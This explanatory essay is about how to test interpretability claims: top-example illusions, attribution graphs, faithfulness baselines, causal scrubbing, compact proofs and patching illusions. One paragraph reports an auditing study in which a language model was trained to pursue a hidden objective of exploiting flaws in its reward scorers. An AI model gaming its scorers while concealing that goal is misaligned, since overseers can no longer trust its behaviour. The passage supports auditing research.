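| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

People rarely found patterns in random sentences, so the patterns they found in the sentences that most activated a neuron were real. But they found patterns just as often in the sentences that most activated a random direction in BERT's activation space. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a special role. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

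Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and share a subject. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy have a lot in common, as do the ten northernmost in Japan, but neither list would help someone work out what "north" means.

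Top examples can also fail to show a real pattern. In the Quora questions, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. The neuron's top examples would contain few instances of "quick", but hardly anyone would notice one word missing from ten sentences. The team had to look at the whole range of activations to find this relationship.

The study covered only 25 neurons, all in the last layer of one model, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. Later researchers have tried to avoid it by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that make a particular next word more likely, takes each set of top examples from at least two of the many smaller datasets that make up the Pile. This is an improvement, but two datasets would not have been enough to reveal all three apparent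 meanings of neuron 221. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly to only one kind of text.

These lists affect more than the reader's impression of single neurons, because labels based on them also appear in pictures of whole circuits.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of boxes and arrows that traces how a language model gets from a prompt to its next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the current method, which works roughly as follows:

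1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates their output using features that are easier to interpret.
2. They run one prompt and compute the direct effect of each active feature and input token on other features and on the output. "Error nodes" stand for whatever the substitute failed to imitate.
3. They prune the graph, keeping the parts that contribute most to the output, because the full graph is far too large to read.
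4. They label the remaining features, largely from the texts that activate them most, and group by hand the ones that seem to have the same role.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After pruning and grouping, the graph has a box for Dallas, which leads to a box for Texas, which leads to a box for saying "Austin". The diagram is easy to follow and matches how a person might answer, but it covers one prompt and omits most of the original graph. A viewer who concludes that it contains everything the model did, or that the model always finds capitals this way, is inferring more than it shows. The diagram is also built by taking as given where the attention heads attend, so it can't explain why they moved information from one word to another.

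Grouping features also requires judgment. A box labelled "Texas" may contain several features that respond to somewhat different texts. Whoever grouped them decided that the differences didn't matter for this answer. Another researcher might have grouped them differently and drawn a more complicated diagram from the same numbers.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It treats the graphs as hypotheses to test by changing the model's activations. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This experiment, rather than the clarity of the Dallas diagram, provides good evidence for the diagram's middle step.

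Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published examples are success cases. Readers who forget this will overestimate how often the method works. Selection seems to matter much more here than it did for the synthetic images, where hand-picked units were hardly easier than random ones.

The figure also measures satisfaction, not accuracy, although the researchers tested many of their hypotheses. The share of prompts for which the graph accurately describes the model could be higher or lower than a quarter.

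Other people can now look into this, because Anthropic released software for making the graphs in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) says, with suitable caution, that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The software, *circuit-tracer*, lets users annotate a graph in a web browser and set features to new values to check whether the output changes as expected. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

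Reading a graph still takes a lot of work. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes printing out activations and annotating them by hand for several days. Its author then began comparing how features respond to related prompts, which makes the labels depend less on one example. With public tools, researchers could also draw graphs for a random sample of prompts and report how many of the graphs led to correct predictions, which would be more informative than another set of successful examples.

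### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

In each of these cases, viewers could draw a wrong conclusion from what the picture showed. Pictures that add no information might also make people believe a claim. The best-known evidence for this is a 2008 study by David McCabe and Alan Castel, in which readers found accounts of brain research more convincing when a brain scan accompanied the text.

Later research has not supported this result well. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten attempts to replicate it, with nearly 2,000 participants, and concluded that a brain image has little or no effect on whether people believe a claim. Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations more satisfying, but that finding doesn't depend on images, because they added text, not images, to the explanations.

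These replications make it unlikely that pictures have a general power to persuade, but they are less relevant to heat maps than they seem, because the brain scans were decoration that readers could ignore while judging the text. A saliency map is often the main evidence that a network used the right part of an image. Even someone immune to decoration could reason sensibly from a saliency map and still be misled, if the map doesn't depend on the network.

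Animation may have a stronger effect than still images. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes an experiment in which people learned about a road accident from either a computer animation or text with a diagram. Those who saw the animation showed more than twice as much hindsight bias, measured by how inevitable they thought the outcome was. Roese and Vohs suggest two reasons. An animation has a point of view, and people hold whoever dominates a scene more responsible for what happens. It is also easy to take in, and people may mistake that ease for certainty, as Trout suggested in his work on fluency.

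Most published heat maps and attribution graphs are static images, so they are closer to the diagram, which caused less bias. An animation of a signal passing through a network, one labelled feature at a time, would be more worrying because it could make the answer look inevitable even if the model gave it only a slightly higher probability than another.

Technically trained people who use interpretability tools at work also misread the displays. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using such tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. The study didn't compare charts with the same information in words, so the excessive trust may have come from the tools' reputation rather than the pictures.

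Roese and Vohs give two rules for using visualisations. Viewers should look at the same data in several ways at once, so that no single arbitrary view dominates, and they should remove part of the data to see how much the picture changes. Either rule would have exposed the problem with neuron 221, since the pattern of songs disappears without the Quora questions.

### Errors that only a picture reveals

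Mistakes that are hard to see in summary numbers can be obvious in a picture. Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted the sentences from their four collections as points, and the points formed four separate clusters, which an average activation for each neuron would not have shown. The plot helped them see why the same neuron had different top examples in each collection. They then trained a classifier to identify which collection a sentence came from, and its high accuracy confirmed the separation.

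Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar case in 2019. An image classifier recognised horses accurately, but heat maps often highlighted a corner of the photograph where many of the dataset's horse pictures had a line of text naming their source. When the researchers added the same text to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

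## How to test a circuit explanation without relying on how it feels

A circuit explanation needs an experiment to confirm it, as the heat maps of horse photographs did, but no single test protects against every mistake. A researcher who already knows an experiment's result needs a different safeguard from one whose explanation is too vague for any result to contradict.

### Writing predictions down first

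Writing down a prediction before each experiment guards against hindsight bias, and adding a probability lets researchers score the prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration, a formal version of this practice, after discovering how many of their published findings were false positives.

A circuit researcher can do the same in a notebook. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher uses a circuit explanation to make ten predictions, such as "ablating this head will make the model choose the wrong name more often". They are 90 percent sure of each prediction, and six come true. The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. If *p* is the probability someone gives to a prediction, and *o* is 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't, then for *n* predictions

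Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Each correct prediction adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the score is 3.3/10, or 0.33. Someone who said "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.25 without knowing anything about the circuit. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a person whose 90 percent predictions come true 90 percent of the time would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1.3 percent of the time.

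Always saying "50 percent" is too weak a rival when one outcome is much more common than the other. If only one head in ten changes the answer when ablated, someone who gives every head a 10 percent chance will score 0.09 with no explanation at all. Barez and colleagues propose a measure that deals with this by comparing two groups of people on inputs that are new to them:

explanation utility = *P*(correct prediction | with explanation) − *P*(correct prediction | no explanation)

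They warn that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in other fields.

A prediction is a good test only if a rival explanation would predict something else. The interventions on permutation networks were not a good test, because they gave similar results on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down what the best rival explanation predicts and choosing an experiment where the two predictions differ.

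Trout thinks prediction is "over-rated", because people can know what contributed to a plane crash, for example, without having been able to predict it. Similarly, a researcher who ablates a Name Mover Head and predicts that the model will answer wrongly may be mistaken only because the Backup Name Movers take over. So one failed prediction doesn't always refute an explanation.

Unlike a crash investigator, a circuit researcher can disable the backups as well and predict again. If the researcher has to add a new exception after every failure, the explanation is probably wrong. Success isn't conclusive either, since a wrong explanation can still give the right answer, as Newton's did about the dice.

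Scoring written predictions would also give researchers regular feedback. Similar training eliminated overconfidence in the study by Arkes and colleagues, but scoring might improve only researchers' judgement of single heads.

### Comparing a circuit with others of the same size

A high faithfulness score is less impressive if it is easy to get. When a circuit includes a large part of the network, many other selections of the same size might do almost as well. Researchers can check this by drawing random circuits of equal size from the same trained network. Suppose that 30 out of 200 random circuits are at least as faithful as the proposed one. Then

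*p* = (1 + 30) / (200 + 1) ≈ 0.15

About one in seven random circuits scores as well as the proposed one, so the score is weak evidence that the researchers found the right parts. A separate test is to run the method on a network with random weights, to see whether it finds explanations even when the network has learned nothing.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared four published circuits with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until each circuit had enough connections. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model's connections, so Wang and colleagues clearly hadn't chosen an arbitrary set of heads.

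Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that researchers have added to it.

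They applied these to the four published circuits and to two that people had built by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing variable names in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Identifying the indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
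| Choosing a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19") | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits in the last two rows come from GPT-2 small, and the other published ones come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads passed their minimality test, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

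Failing the equivalence test may not be serious, because the test counts how often the circuit scores lower than the model but not by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse on nearly every sentence therefore fails. A pass on the equivalence or independence test can also mean little, because a circuit passes when researchers find no significant difference or relationship, and they are less likely to find one when they have little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real fault.

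Like the faithfulness score, these comparisons test the choice of parts but not the circuit narrative.

### Making an explanation precise enough to fail

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a way to test what a circuit's parts do. Their idea is that any explanation of a network implies researchers could swap certain activations without affecting its behaviour. They make all of those swaps and check whether the behaviour changes.

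In one of their examples, a network receives three numbers and has to work out whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. A simplified version of the test goes like this:

1. Choose an input, such as 5, 6, 7.
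2. Find another input on which A should reach the same result, such as 8, 0, 4, where the first number is also greater than 3. Use A's activation from that input instead.
3. The explanation says that A uses only the first number, so when computing A's activation, take the second and third numbers from a random input.
4. Do the same for B, and replace C's activation with its activation on a random input.
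5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

If the explanation is correct, performance should hardly change. If A also uses the second number, the exchanges will scramble information the network depends on, and performance will probably fall.

Chan and colleagues take replacement activations from other inputs because setting an activation to zero, or to its average, can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Activations from other inputs have the usual range and variation but carry no information about the current input, except what should be there according to the explanation.

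They applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. In their explanation, two heads check whether the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Another head checks that no closing bracket comes too early. These claims are exact enough to determine which activations researchers may exchange.

They also used it to test the familiar description of induction heads in a two-layer language model. The description was a useful start, but it needed refining even for a model this small. They improved it step by step, which let them measure the mechanisms behind the heads' behaviour more precisely than earlier ablations had.

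The method can't detect every false explanation, because it only tests how an explanation sorts inputs into groups. For example, "A is active when the first number is greater than 3" and "A is active when the first number is 3 or less" contradict each other but sort the inputs into the same two groups, so they allow the same exchanges and get the same score. Researchers would have to look at A's activations to decide between them. If researchers claim that nearly everything in the network matters, their explanation can also pass easily, because it allows hardly any exchanges. A good score therefore means little unless the explanation is also specific.

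Another method, compact proofs, uses an explanation to prove a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend it because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. A better explanation should allow a higher guarantee from a shorter proof. The guarantees for group multiplication came from this method. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues first tried it on an easier task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), training 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

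Their explanation was that the network's single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number increases by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. Without an explanation, proving how accurate the network is would require running all 64⁴ inputs, or nearly 17 million. The explanation makes it possible to check far fewer cases, for instance because it implies that the order of the numbers barely matters.

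| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each one | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues split the network into paths, which reduced the work by a factor of about four million and lost less than five percentage points of accuracy. Relying on more of the explanation shortened the proof further but lost much more accuracy, because the explanation was not completely faithful to the network.

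Because these proofs assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves open, a high guarantee is very strong evidence, and nobody can get one by writing a more appealing explanation. A low guarantee is ambiguous, because real networks contain small deviations that look like noise, and assuming the worst about each one can reduce the guarantee to nothing even when the explanation is mostly right. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method, and it gets worse as networks gain components.

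### Practising on networks with known circuits

Researchers can check their methods and their own judgment on networks whose workings they already know. Shi and colleagues' two hand-built circuits came from Tracr, which converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. One circuit reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens in a sequence that are the letter *x*. Both passed all three strict tests, which is reassuring because correct circuits should pass.

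Weights that come from a program may look quite unlike learned weights. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks, reduces this problem by training networks to follow a circuit that its developers chose in advance. For ordinary trained models, Barez and colleagues describe the MIB benchmark, which sets standard tasks for methods that look for circuits or for where a network represents a particular piece of information. Standard tasks make it harder for a method's inventors to test it only on examples that suit it.

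In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic exercise. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and asked four teams to discover the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The organisers knew the answer and the teams didn't, so a satisfying but false explanation would have failed. But the teams could also study the training data and the model's behaviour, so their success isn't evidence for circuit explanations in particular.

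Such networks could also provide the calibration exercises that Trout said scientists lack. Researchers could rate their confidence in an explanation of each network and then check the answer. Someone who is right about only 60 percent of the explanations they feel 90 percent sure of would have good reason to trust that feeling less. They would still need to be careful with large language models, where they may be wrong more often than on small networks with tidy circuits.

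### When a good score misleads

Replacing feelings with scores helps only if the scores measure the right thing. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that small changes in how researchers ablate a network can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score, so the score partly reflects the researchers' choices. Shi and colleagues found that disabling the indirect object circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model when they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence with different names, but not when they set activations to zero. They concluded that researchers can't judge a circuit just by how much damage its removal does.

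One common score has an additional problem. Researchers run the model on a normal input and on an altered one, then patch activations from the normal run into the altered one and calculate

recovery = (patched − altered) / (normal − altered)

A recovery score near 1 is meant to show that the patched parts account for most of the behaviour, but the score can go far above 1 when the model scores almost the same on the normal and altered inputs. If it scores 3.0 on the normal input, 2.9 on the altered one and 3.2 after patching, recovery is 0.3/0.1, or 300 percent. Barez and colleagues mention a newer version that always stays between 0 and 1, but researchers still have to decide which ablation to use. They could reduce the risk of choosing one that favours their explanation by naming their main method in advance and reporting the results of several others.

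Patching can also produce exactly the expected output for the wrong reason. Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a component's whole output. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that this can create an interpretability illusion, a result that looks like a valid explanation but doesn't reflect the network's computation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagree. Both teams discuss a tiny network that copies its input *x* using three hidden units:

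*H*₁ = *x*, *H*₂ = 0, *H*₃ = *x*

output = (0 × *H*₁) + (2 × *H*₂) + (1 × *H*₃)

If the input is 1, the units are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. Only *H*₃ carries the signal, because the output ignores *H*₁, and *H*₂ is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines *H*₁ and *H*₂ equally, using a run where the input was 5. The units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch worked by activating *H*₂, which the network never does by itself, but the researcher could easily conclude that the network carries its signal in *H*₁ and *H*₂.

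Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore and patching only the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original result an illusion. Wu and colleagues reply that *H*₃ also fails this test, although everyone agrees that it carries the signal. Patching what remains of *H*₃ changes the output to only 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which therefore does better on the test than the correct one.

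These numbers assume that the remaining part of the direction is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But with rescaling, both patches in this example give 5, and the test flags neither direction. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the misleading direction in this network.

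Wu and colleagues also doubt that the illusion occurs in real language models. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2's MLPs that carries the position of a name in the indirect object task. Their patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent in some of Wu and colleagues' work on another model. Wu and colleagues infer from this that there was no relevant structure to find. Makelov and colleagues instead measured the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same.

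Who is right depends partly on what a researcher claims. The patch in the tiny network supports the claim that changing a direction controls the output. It is poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction, because no input ever sets the units to 3, 2 and 1. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether ordinary inputs produce activations similar to the patched ones.

Published explanations can also be a poor standard for judging new ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a system, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that designs experiments on the parts of a circuit and explains what those parts do. Another language model judged how well the system's explanations matched published ones for six circuits, and the system seemed competitive with human experts. But some of the published explanations were doubtful. One paper had called a head in Pythia-160M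 a previous-token head, yet in 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

Claude could also recite the indirect object circuit from memory, including the head numbers. To test whether it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its performance fell sharply once more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled, so memory may have helped but can't fully explain its success.

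*Pitfalls* therefore proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers used this to score ways of grouping the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher score means that heads are more interchangeable with others in their own group than with heads in other groups. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and Claude's groups averaged 0.03. This is independent evidence that the experts' groups are better than chance, but 0.21 is far from perfect, and the test can't show whether "Name Mover" is the right description of a group.

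### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Some researchers prefer to test whether an explanation is useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Later that year, they described a broader "pragmatic" approach: choosing measurable tasks that resemble a real problem and judging methods by whether they help with those tasks. *The Dead Salmons* takes a similar view, treating explanations as models that are valuable when they let people predict and control a system.

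In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use this standard to argue for spending less on the field. They describe its returns after more than a decade as "roughly nonexistent". For example, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind researchers also spent months analysing a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, then found that the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

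Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that success is possible. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. Any short explanation would leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, since Wang and colleagues never claimed to summarise GPT-2 small. But the point about unusual cases applies to their circuit, which reproduces few of the model's mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has used this approach in his own research, and the article lists its successes but examines its failures less closely than those of circuit research.

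Other researchers still defend the more ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in 2025 that the field should keep pursuing it, and that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Usefulness is also a flawed test of truth. Meng and colleagues successfully edited facts in layers that were not necessarily where the model stored them. A false explanation can be useful for a long time and then fail when conditions change, which may be when people most need a true one.

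Usefulness is a better guide to which research deserves more time and money. Like prediction, it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about an explanation, as long as researchers compare the explanation with a simple alternative. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The experiment didn't test circuit explanations or human researchers, but without this comparison, researchers could have credited the tools with predictions that agents could make from the transcript alone.

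### Questions to ask about a circuit explanation

Readers usually can't repeat a paper's experiments, but they can look for results that answer these questions. The answers here are for the indirect object circuit.

| Question | Answer for the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|
| Did the explanation correctly predict results on new kinds of input? | Partly. The network made more errors on sentences with two Marys, as the explanation implies, but fewer than it implies. |
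| Does the circuit do better than random ones? | Yes. Shi and colleagues found that it was more faithful even than much larger random circuits. |
| Would a different explanation pass the same tests? | Yes, at least for some tests. A version without the Backup and Negative heads was about as faithful. |
| Did researchers test what the parts do, as well as which parts matter? | Mostly, though Wang and colleagues skipped some checks. |
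| Do the scores stay similar under another ablation method? | Not always. The circuit matched far more of the model's wrong answers under one method than under another. |
| Does the explanation help people do something they couldn't do as well without it? | This is unclear. It led Wang and colleagues to their trick sentences, but it wasn't essential for finding them. |

Given these answers, a reader can be confident that the 26 heads matter for sentences like the ones Wang and colleagues used. The reader has much less reason to trust the explanation of what those heads do when the sentence follows another pattern or when GPT-2 small gets the answer wrong.
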